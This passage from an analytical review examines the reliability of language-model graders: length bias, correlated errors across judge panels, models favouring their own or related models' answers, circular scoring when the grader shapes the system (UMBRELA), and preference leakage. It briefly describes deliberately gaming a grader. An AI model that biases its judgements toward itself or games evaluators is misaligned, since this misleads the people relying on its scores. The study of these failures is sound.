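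Other studies of competition proofs are more favourable. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced an automatic proof grader that uses reference solutions and grading guidelines. Across 14 models, its average grades correlated with experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal models, the correlation on advanced problems was 0.87. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), experts graded one full run from each of two Gemini models without knowing the source of the proofs. Their scores were highly consistent with an automatic grader's.

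These results are compatible with the less favourable ones, because averaging over many proofs reduces the effect of mistakes on individual proofs. Correlation also doesn't detect uniformly generous grading, so a grader that added the same amount to every model's average would still score a perfect 1. A grader may therefore be good enough to rank 14 quite different models but a poor choice for telling a student whether a proof is correct. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* recommends human verification when individual grades have to be accurate.

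### Length and other shared biases

The early graders in MT-Bench tended to score long answers higher, and some newer ones still do. In the Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues told the models not to let length affect their scores, then measured how much it still did. The table shows how the odds of a higher rating changed when an answer was one standard deviation longer. A value of 1 means no effect.

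| Grader | Effect of length on the odds | Criteria on which it matched the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | × 1.20 | – |
| MedGemma | × 1.11 | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5 | × 1.20 | 2 of 11 |
| GPT-OSS | × 1.98 | 0 of 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | × 2.57 | 4 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 3.38 | 1 of 11 |

Claude's scores matched the doctors' average scores best, but answer length affected Claude's scores far more than the doctors'. A developer could probably raise a chatbot's score from Claude by making its answers longer, with much less effect on the doctors' scores. GPT-5 graded too harshly, but length affected its scores no more than the doctors', so a model grader won't necessarily be strongly influenced by length.

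*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared human and model ratings of verbosity, using 2,500 responses from 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated the responses from other developers' models, and 151 people rated a subset of 300 responses. Across the 25 models, the correlation between average verbosity rating and average word count was 0.87 for the model graders and 0.44 for people. Verbosity here meant something closer to padding, such as disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers, so a long answer shouldn't count as verbose if the question needs one. The model graders seem to have relied heavily on length as a shortcut.

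The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the human ratings were noisy. Their reliability was only 0.31, so even a perfect relationship with length would have produced a correlation of only about √0.31, or 0.56. Correcting for this noise raises the human correlation from 0.44 to 0.79 (0.44 divided by 0.56), which is not far below 0.87. The 95% interval for the uncorrected human correlation was also wide, from 0.08 to 0.73.

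An evaluator can't detect the effect of length on scores by checking whether several model graders agree. Suppose 30% of the variation in each grader's scores comes from the quality that people care about, 50% from length, which affects all the graders in the same way, and 20% from quirks of the individual grader. If the three are unrelated, any two graders' scores will correlate at 0.80, which looks excellent, but each grader's scores will correlate with quality at only √0.30, or 0.55. Averaging the scores of a very large panel removes the individual quirks but leaves the length effect, so the correlation with quality rises only to √(0.30 ÷ 0.80), or 0.61.

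Real graders show this pattern. In the Rwanda study, the average kappa between two models was 0.53, more than twice the 0.22 between a model and a doctor. In the study of programming feedback, all 14 graders missed the same 26% or so of the invalid items. If each grader had caught a quarter of the invalid items independently of the others, all 14 would have missed fewer than 2% (0.75¹⁴). Part of the overlap may be because some mistakes are harder to spot than others, but a fifteenth grader of the same kind would still be unlikely to catch the ones that the first 14 missed.

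Contreras found a possible shared bias when the 25 models answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour. On responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user, their self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model graders' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference remained after Contreras controlled for length and formatting. An evaluator who checked the questionnaire against model graders alone would have concluded that it worked fairly well. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from 25 models and a single test with p = 0.04, uncorrected for the other comparisons.

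### Would stronger graders close the gaps?

Stronger models grade better in some of these experiments. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro passed about half as many flawed proofs as Llama 4 Maverick. But general ability doesn't reliably predict grading ability. Jain and colleagues found that a high rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard didn't predict how well a model caught invalid feedback.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had cheap and expensive models grade the same 200 Olympiad proofs, each with a reference solution, and compared their grades with those of experts.

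| Grader | Agreement on pass or fail | Kappa | Rank correlation with experts | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | 0.623 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | 0.660 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | 0.715 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.645 | 0.704 | $28.61 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | – | $0 |

The two cheap models were no worse than the expensive ones at grading pass or fail, within a margin of five points. A third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, did worse. GPT-OSS-120B's result was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The expensive models were better at ranking proofs by quality.

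Much of the cheap models' success probably came from having the reference solution. Grayzel cites another study in which graders had no reference and the cheap ones trailed by about 10% in accuracy. Ospanov and colleagues also found that the best model's agreement with experts fell sharply without a reference and marking scheme. A stronger grader may therefore help a lot only when the evaluator lacks good reference answers.

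None of these studies isolates the effect of grader strength. A better test would have several generations of models from the same developers grade the same outputs with the same instructions, both with and without a reference. At least two experts would grade every output independently, so that the researchers could compare each model's agreement with an expert to the agreement between experts. The researchers would report sensitivity and specificity for each criterion, and include pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content. When a model and the experts disagreed, another expert would decide which grade was right without knowing which came from the model, because otherwise a grader that had become better than the experts would appear to have become worse.

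The test would also need plenty of bad outputs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a grader that passes 38% of flawed proofs from one that passes 28%, researchers would need about 340 flawed proofs per grader, or probably fewer if both grade the same proofs. QEDBench has more than 400 that experts have already graded, so researchers could run newer models on it cheaply. However, the proofs are public, and newer models may have seen the experts' grades in training.

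Old proofs also can't show whether graders are keeping up with the models they grade. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and the rest may be harder to find. If a new grader catches 80% of the flaws in proofs from 2025 but only 60% of those in proofs by the latest models, the gap remains for the models evaluators most want to test, even though it has closed for older ones. Researchers would need to add proofs by each new generation of models and pay experts to grade them.

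## Whether models favour their own answers

When a model grader ranks its own answer first, it may be biased, or its answer may be the best one. Counting how often a model prefers its own answers can't distinguish between these explanations. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always beats a much weaker rival can correctly choose its own answer every time.

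Evaluators can separate self-preference from answer quality by having other models grade the same answer. Suppose a model ranks its own answer second out of eight, and seven other models rank that answer fifth on average. The quality of the answer can't explain the three-place gap, because all eight graders read the same text. This comparison can also reveal bias in a weak model that ranks its own answer low, for example sixth when every other grader ranks it eighth.

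### Eight models grade one another's medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used this method in a Stanford-led study of two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The models answered 620 questions that US physicians had submitted through the medical platform OpenEvidence. Each model then received all eight answers to a question, without names and in random order. It scored them on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The main measure of self-preference was:

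Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote the answer

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. The average was +1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models favoured their own answers.

| Model | Average rank from all eight graders | Answer Rank Bias | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
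|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The two Qwen models placed their own answers higher than the other graders did. The last column alone would hide this bias, because both models ranked most competing answers above their own. Claude Opus 5's bias score is moderate, but it could not have been much above +1.0, because the other graders already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0. The measure therefore can't show how strongly a model at the top of the ranking favours itself.

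Comparing scores instead of ranks can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other graders did. But it ranked those answers above 93.7% of competing answers, so it presumably graded other models' answers even more strictly.

Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 100 questions without the five criteria, and the bias was +1.26 positions. On another 200 questions they labelled every answer with its model's name, which reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard, because the bias is present even when the grader doesn't know which model wrote each answer.

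The same models also played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. All eight then graded the transcripts after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was smaller here, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer. The study used 13,760 judgements in total, including the extra checks.

The paper appeared before physicians had finished reviewing the answers, which limits what it can show about any one model. GPT-5.6 Sol might have ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did because it applied a treatment guideline that they missed, in which case its ranking would be correct.

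This explanation can't hold for all eight models, however. The places in any ranking of eight answers average 4.5, so if every model had placed its own answer correctly, those placements would also average 4.5. The win rates in the table imply an average of 3.4. On average, then, the models placed their own answers about one position too high, whatever order physicians would have chosen. Human grades are still needed to find out which models overrated their own answers.

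If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe, it will recommend the drug when acting as a doctor and approve that recommendation when acting as a grader. This would produce self-preference even if the model could not recognise its own work, so the result does not show that models favour answers because they are their own.

### How much of the preference is deserved

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, make the best case that self-preference is often harmless. They used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Eleven open-weight models, mostly from 2024, compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

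The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. Models that were better at a task were also better at grading it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When a strong model chooses its own answer, the usual reason may be that the answer is better.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's own maths answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose it has the only correct answer in 96 of 100 pairs and chooses its own answer in all of them. If the other answer is the correct one in the remaining four pairs, and the model still chooses its own in three, then it is right 97% of the times it chooses itself, but it has recognised only one of its four mistakes. This barely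 lowers the grader's average accuracy, but it does much more harm to a benchmark meant to find the strong model's mistakes.

Even the 86% may reflect difficulty rather than favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong probably finds it hard, and might accept the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to this kind of difficulty. If that is right, a more capable grader would remove most of the measured self-preference. Chen and colleagues also found that their graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before judging.

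More capable graders are not reliably more neutral, though. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 ordinary prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of them among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. They counted how often a model chose its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in similar pairs written by other models.

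LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%. Thirteen of the 20 models could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 percentage points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8, and three were close to neutral.

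The negative results are hard to interpret. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, more than the margin for calling two answers equal. If they scored Claude's answers too high, a Claude grader that scored them accurately would appear biased against itself. Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing graders on the same answer, which may be one reason all their results point in the same direction.

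### Self-preference on objective criteria

Rubrics with narrow yes-or-no criteria leave less room for taste, so they might prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this with 12 models and criteria that a program could check. Some criteria came from IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the grader had to judge whether code would pass a particular test.

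The measure looks only at criteria that an answer really failed:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

Each share is 1 minus the grader's specificity for the models in question. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. A few models had ratios at or below 1. On IFEval, nearly all the ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, and most of those were too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

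GPT-5's ratio looks worse than it is. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader on LiveCodeBench, getting 97% of its verdicts right, so it rarely passed other models' failures. Passing 0.5% of their failures and 10% of its own would give a ratio of 20. Its failures may also have been harder to spot, because strong programmers make subtler mistakes. When the researchers compared code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to zero in the easiest one. Difficulty therefore explains part of the gap, but apparently not all of it.

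The researchers also regraded HealthBench. They had no correct verdicts to compare with, so they used the majority vote of five models from different families. After they adjusted for each grader's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than the majority did. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself 10.9 points more than the majority did, and gave GPT-5 12.5 points less. The two Llama 4 models showed no self-preference.

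Graders were especially likely to favour their own answers on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on criteria that deduct points for doing something wrong. This is a concern for a medical benchmark because the deductions are often meant to catch dangerous advice.

### How favouritism can reverse a ranking

Equal leniency towards two models only shrinks the gap between them, but leniency towards one of them can reverse their order.

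Suppose a grader marks 100 answers from each of two models. Model A is unrelated to the grader, while Model B is from the same model family. The grader recognises both models' good answers equally well, but identifies 70% of A's bad answers and only 30% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B (related to the grader) |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.30 |
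| Good answers passed | 76 of 80 | 57 of 60 |
| Bad answers passed | 6 of 20 | 28 of 40 |
| Observed pass rate | 82% | 85% |

Model B is 20 points worse than Model A but appears to be three points better. The grader passes B's bad answers 2.3 times as often as A's. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio on LiveCodeBench is larger.

Correcting the scores for grader error makes this worse if the evaluator measured the error rates only on Model A. A's score returns to 80%, but B's becomes (0.85 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65, or about 85%, so B's false lead grows from three points to almost five. With B's own specificity, the same formula gives B's true score of 60%.

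A much weaker bias is enough to reverse the order of close competitors. If B's true rate were 78%, a drop in the grader's specificity for B from 0.70 to 0.64 would do it.

### Preference for related models

To avoid having a model grade itself, an evaluator may use another model from the same developer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether such graders favour answers from their own family, using four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Graders from each family compared answers from every pair of families, shown in both orders, and made 9,312 judgements in total. No model graded its own answers.

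Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing a grader's support for its own family's answers with other graders' support for the same answers. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other graders gave them 42.1%, a bias of 7.6 percentage points. Qwen's bias was also 7.6 points, Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4. Measuring instead how much more often a grader supports its own family than other families gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none. That measure mostly reflects answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's were the worst.

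The researchers also checked these results against human judgement. Two annotators with graduate training compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to the analysis didn't reduce the family effect. But the human check was noisy (the kappa between the annotators was 0.48), and the models are old.

The medical study suggests that newer models do the same. Ansari and colleagues found that graders placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families did. This average combines graders' own answers with their relatives' answers, which the paper doesn't report separately. If each grader had favoured only its own answers, by about 1.22 positions, the average would have been about 0.61. The graders must therefore have favoured their relatives' answers nearly as much as their own.

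The HealthBench experiment offers weaker support. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* reports that Gemma graders overrated other Gemma models, and the two larger Gemma graders raised Gemma 3 4B's score by 3.1 and 4.4 points. But the two smaller Qwen graders raised it by 4.1 and 4.9 points. Those graders may just have been bad at noticing a weak model's mistakes.

### Self-recognition or familiar wording

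According to Chae and colleagues, two papers from 2024 proposed the main explanations for self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued that models favour text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own.

Familiar wording would also explain family preference, since related models tend to write alike. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each grader assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. Text from the grader's own family was about twice as probable, per word or piece of a word, as text from other families. When they adjusted for this, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since a grader might give an answer both a high probability and a high score because it agrees with the answer's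 content.

Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. Each model made 30 selections. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

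Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. But some models had made better selections, and some graders were more generous. After the researchers controlled for both and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference, because a model's own choices should be familiar to it. The result seems just as consistent with the idea that wording matters, since every selection used the same prewritten sentences.

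The researchers then told the graders who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Graders scored a selection 0.43 points higher when told it was "your own selection" than when told it came from "another language model". The effect was about the same whether the label was true or false, and all ten graders shifted in the same direction. In a second test on research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

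This appears to conflict with the medical study, where revealing names slightly reduced self-preference, but the labels were different. Ansari and colleagues showed the names of eight models, and a model may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous. Evaluators should therefore be careful with systems that ask a model to review "your previous answer", even if hiding model names elsewhere has little effect.

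### Outside graders and panels

Changing the prompt can reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased models to choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Most of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%, so the average reduction for the other three models was less than 20%. Asking the graders to explain their reasoning first didn't reliably help, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning can uncover a mistake in a calculation, but it may only justify a grader's preference for a style.

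A more direct remedy is to use a grader from a model family that isn't in the comparison. Such a grader has no answers of its own to favour, though it may still favour models that write like it or that learned from its outputs. If a benchmark compares the best models from every major developer, however, the only graders left are weaker and may miss more mistakes.

Many evaluators grade with a panel of models so that no single model's preference decides the result. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference on IFEval but didn't eliminate it. The vote was at least as accurate as any of the five models alone.

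In the medical study, the remaining bias changed the order of two models. On the full panel of eight, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 4.39. Leaving out each model's vote on its own answer changes these to about 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Sonnet ahead. Sol still benefits from the vote of its relative, GPT-5.6 Terra. An evaluator can exclude relatives' votes too, but a slightly different panel then grades each model, and some panels may be stricter than others.

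Panel members also tend to make the same mistakes, as the 14 graders of programming feedback did. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language puzzles that 100 people had already labelled. In the main set, the models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent graders the panel was worth:

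effective votes = number of graders ÷ [1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation between their errors]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent graders is less than one.

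| Data set | Panel of nine | Best single grader | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% correct | 71.8% correct | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% correct | 84.2% correct | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% correct | 91.2% correct | 2.5 |

If the nine models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote on MNLI would have been right about 94% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and that figure, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct labels.

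The comparison with the best single grader is a little unfair to panels. Kohli could identify the best grader only because people had labelled the answers, and the best grader on MNLI was not the best on SNLI. An evaluator without human labels might pick a poor grader, and a panel protects against that. Many of the puzzles are also ambiguous, so the models' shared "errors" include readings that a large minority of people would accept. People's errors also overlap, though less than the models' do. Kohli estimated that the human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

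This study didn't test self-preference, so it doesn't show that panels fail to reduce it. A panel can dilute a preference that only one member has, but not one that most members share, such as favouring long answers. The choice of members also affects the results. In Awuni and colleagues' study, a panel in which one grader was related to one of the two candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of this was probably ordinary disagreement, since dropping one family from the balanced panel changed up to 13.4% of outcomes.

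Human grades can show whether a grader favours a particular model, if the evaluator estimates specificity separately for each model. About 25 bad answers from each model would usually be enough to detect strong favouritism, such as a specificity of 0.70 for one model and 0.30 for the other. Distinguishing 0.70 from 0.64, a difference that could reverse the order of two models two points apart, would take about 960 from each. Few evaluators will pay for that much human grading, so a narrow win for a model related to the grader should count for very little.

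## Circular scoring when the grader also shapes the system

Scoring is circular when the grader's judgements also helped produce the output it grades. Suppose a search company uses GPT-4o to reorder its results, and an evaluator later uses GPT-4o to grade them. The score will be high partly because the same model ranked and graded the results. Choosing a grader from another developer can avoid family preference, but it doesn't prevent circular scoring if that grader's judgements helped shape the system, which may not be clear from the product's name.

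### How the grader's judgement gets into a system

Developers may use the grader's scores to build or run the system. In training, they can reward answers that score well or throw out examples that score badly. In a finished product, the system can write several drafts and show only the best-scoring one, or fetch 100 documents and move the best-scoring ones to the top (re-ranking). Companies don't always say which models their products use in the background.

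The evaluated model may also have learned from text that the grader wrote. Developers often have a strong model write thousands of answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model has its own name and perhaps a different developer, but it keeps some of the strong model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that most developers don't disclose their training data, so an evaluator usually can't check whether this has happened.

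A single model may also write the questions, reference answers or rubric and then grade answers against them. Its misconceptions become part of the standard, and a system that shares them gets full marks, even if it is unrelated to the grader. QEDBench had a mild version of this problem, since GPT-5.2 Pro graded the proofs with rubrics that it had helped to write. Laura Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), argues that if a language model can infer the expected answer from the question alone, the evaluation only checks that two language models agree. This is harmless when both are right, as with the boiling point of water, but it matters when models tend to make the same mistake or leave out the same thing.

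*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) discusses how independent teams can contaminate an evaluation by accident. The team that builds a system and the team that tests it may both have picked the same popular model.

An invented example shows how circularity changes a score. A system answers 60% of questions correctly, and a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Correct answers that pass make up 57% of all answers and wrong answers that pass make up 12%, so the grader passes 69%. The developer then adds the grader as a filter, and the system keeps writing drafts until one passes. If every draft has the same 60% chance of being correct, 83% of the final answers are correct (57 ÷ 69).

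| | Original system | Same system with the filter | Rival without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 83% | 90% |
| Answers the grader passes | 69% | 100% | 88.5% |

The filter has made the system much better. But if the grader repeats its verdicts, an evaluator who uses the same grader will see a perfect score and rank the system above a rival that is right more often. Correcting for the grader's old error rates gives an impossible accuracy of (1.00 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 108%. Those rates no longer apply because the only mistakes left are ones the grader passes, so its specificity on the filtered system is zero.

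### The dispute over UMBRELA

Search researchers have tested this problem directly. Their main case is UMBRELA, an open-source copy of a grading method from Microsoft's Bing (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, *UMBRELA*, 2024). UMBRELA gives GPT-4o a query and a passage and asks for a grade from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing an answer).

The best evidence for it comes from the 2024 round of TREC. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, analysed 77 sets of results from 19 teams. They took 301 queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen relevance judgements for them in training. NIST's assessors graded 27 queries by the usual manual process, and UMBRELA graded all 301.

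UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. On the 27 shared queries, it gave one of the top two grades to an average of 110 passages per query, compared with 84 for the assessors. It still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did, which is why the researchers thought it could replace them. Soboroff, who had argued against letting models write answer keys, co-wrote the paper.

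This was a good test of UMBRELA, with fresh queries, experienced assessors and a wide range of systems. UMBRELA also covered 11 times as many queries as the assessors, so a system was less likely to rank highly just because a few queries suited it. However, Clarke and Dietz note that few of the submitted systems used anything like a model grader as a component. The close agreement is therefore evidence about systems that don't contain the grader.

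Clarke and Dietz re-ranked all the submitted results using UMBRELA's own grades to see how this would affect the scores. They scored the new rankings twice, once with the human grades and once with UMBRELA's. They used NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list and reaches 1 when the order is ideal.

Re-ranking consistently improved the systems' scores under the human grades. Under UMBRELA's grades, twelve systems reached near-perfect scores above 0.95, but the same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human grades. UMBRELA had also overrated some systems before re-ranking, but the gap was 0.18 for the example Clarke and Dietz single out as an outlier, compared with more than 0.23 for all twelve systems after re-ranking.

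The agreement between the two rankings also fell.

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau, original results | Kendall's tau, after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

For the top 60, the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. The figure for the top five is weak evidence, because five systems make only 10 pairs and a random order would produce a result at least this bad about a quarter of the time. Among the top 20, agreement was already poor and got only slightly worse.

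Some of the fall may also not be due to circular scoring, because re-ranking every system with the same grades makes the systems more alike and so harder for anyone to rank. The inflated scores are stronger evidence of circularity, since similarity between systems can't explain why UMBRELA rated twelve of them as nearly perfect.

The simulation is an extreme case, in which every team adopts the grader at once and uses the same grades that later determine its score. In a milder, real case, a team from the University of Waterloo re-ranked the organisers' baseline using GPT-style relevance grading with a different prompt. The baseline improved by a similar amount under both methods, rising from 9th to 4th place under human grading and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA. Developers can also game a grader on purpose. Another Waterloo entry, submitted to demonstrate this, came 5th under UMBRELA and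 28th under human grading.

### Dietz's feedback loop

Dietz argues that the milder case will gradually turn into the extreme one. She calls the process a co-adaptation spiral, and it works like this:

1. Researchers compare a model grader with people on the systems of the day. The two agree, and other researchers start to treat the grader as a safe substitute.
2. Developers find that using the grader inside their systems makes those systems better, so many of them do it.
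3. The systems on the leaderboard no longer resemble the ones in the original comparison. Many now share the grader's signal, and the scores increasingly measure how closely a system follows it.
4. Systems that echo the grader rise above systems that serve people better, and companies and researchers adopt them.
5. The scores still look healthy, so nobody notices the problem, and more developers copy the winners.

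Her illustration uses BM25, an old search method that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, giving rare words more weight. Suppose an evaluator defines the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns. BM25 will then get a perfect score even if it misses relevant documents. For the query "how to bring down a fever", it might miss an excellent page about reducing a high temperature. A system that found that page would get no credit for it, so Soboroff's objection to machine-written answer keys would apply here too.

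A language model judges relevance much better than BM25 does, so the same mistake is harder to see. The grader's answer key will look sensible to anyone who inspects a few entries, and most of it will be right.

Dietz concedes that systems built with a model grader do improve, as measured by human graders. She cites the re-ranking experiment and later work on graders with several criteria. She objects to using the same grader to measure the improvement. In the invented example above, the filter did raise the system's accuracy from 60% to 83%, but the reported 100% was false.

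The loop is partly a prediction. The UMBRELA simulation supports the claim that scores become unreliable once systems share the grader's signal, but Dietz gives no case of an inferior system becoming widely adopted this way. A search company that tracked user behavior as well as benchmark scores would probably notice if its results got worse. Academic researchers are more likely to be misled, because a benchmark score is often their only evidence that a new method works.

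### Preference leakage

In Dietz's loop, developers know they are using a model grader, but preference leakage can occur without anyone consulting the grader if the evaluated model learned from text the grader wrote.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both to write training data and to grade. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have included other models' text.

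This gave them, for example, one Mistral trained on GPT-4o's answers and another trained on Gemini's. Both answered 500 questions from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, and the graders chose the better answer to each. The researchers measured how much better each trained model did when the grader was the model that had written its training data (its source):

preference leakage score = (win rate from the source − average win rate from both graders) ÷ average win rate from both graders

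They averaged this over the two trained models. Suppose the Mistral trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o grades and 40% when Gemini grades. Its average is 50%, so its score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%. If there are no ties, the other Mistral wins 40% when GPT-4o grades and 60% when Gemini grades, so its score and the overall score are also 20%.

| Pair of models used as sources and graders | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
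|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched models, a score of 23.6% means that the win rate is about 38% or 62%, depending on which grader the evaluator picks. The near-zero scores in the last row are harder to interpret, because the score measures disagreement between two graders and can't detect a bias they share. GPT-4o and Llama may have graded each other's trained models fairly, or they may favor similar responses.

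The researchers then varied the relationship between the grader and the source of the training data, using Mistral with the GPT and Gemini models.

| Relationship of the grader to the source | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader is the source | 23.6% |
| The source learned from the grader's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The source learned from the grader's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
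| Same family and series (for example, GPT-4 Turbo grades, GPT-4o is the source) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo grades, GPT-4o is the source) | 2.8% |

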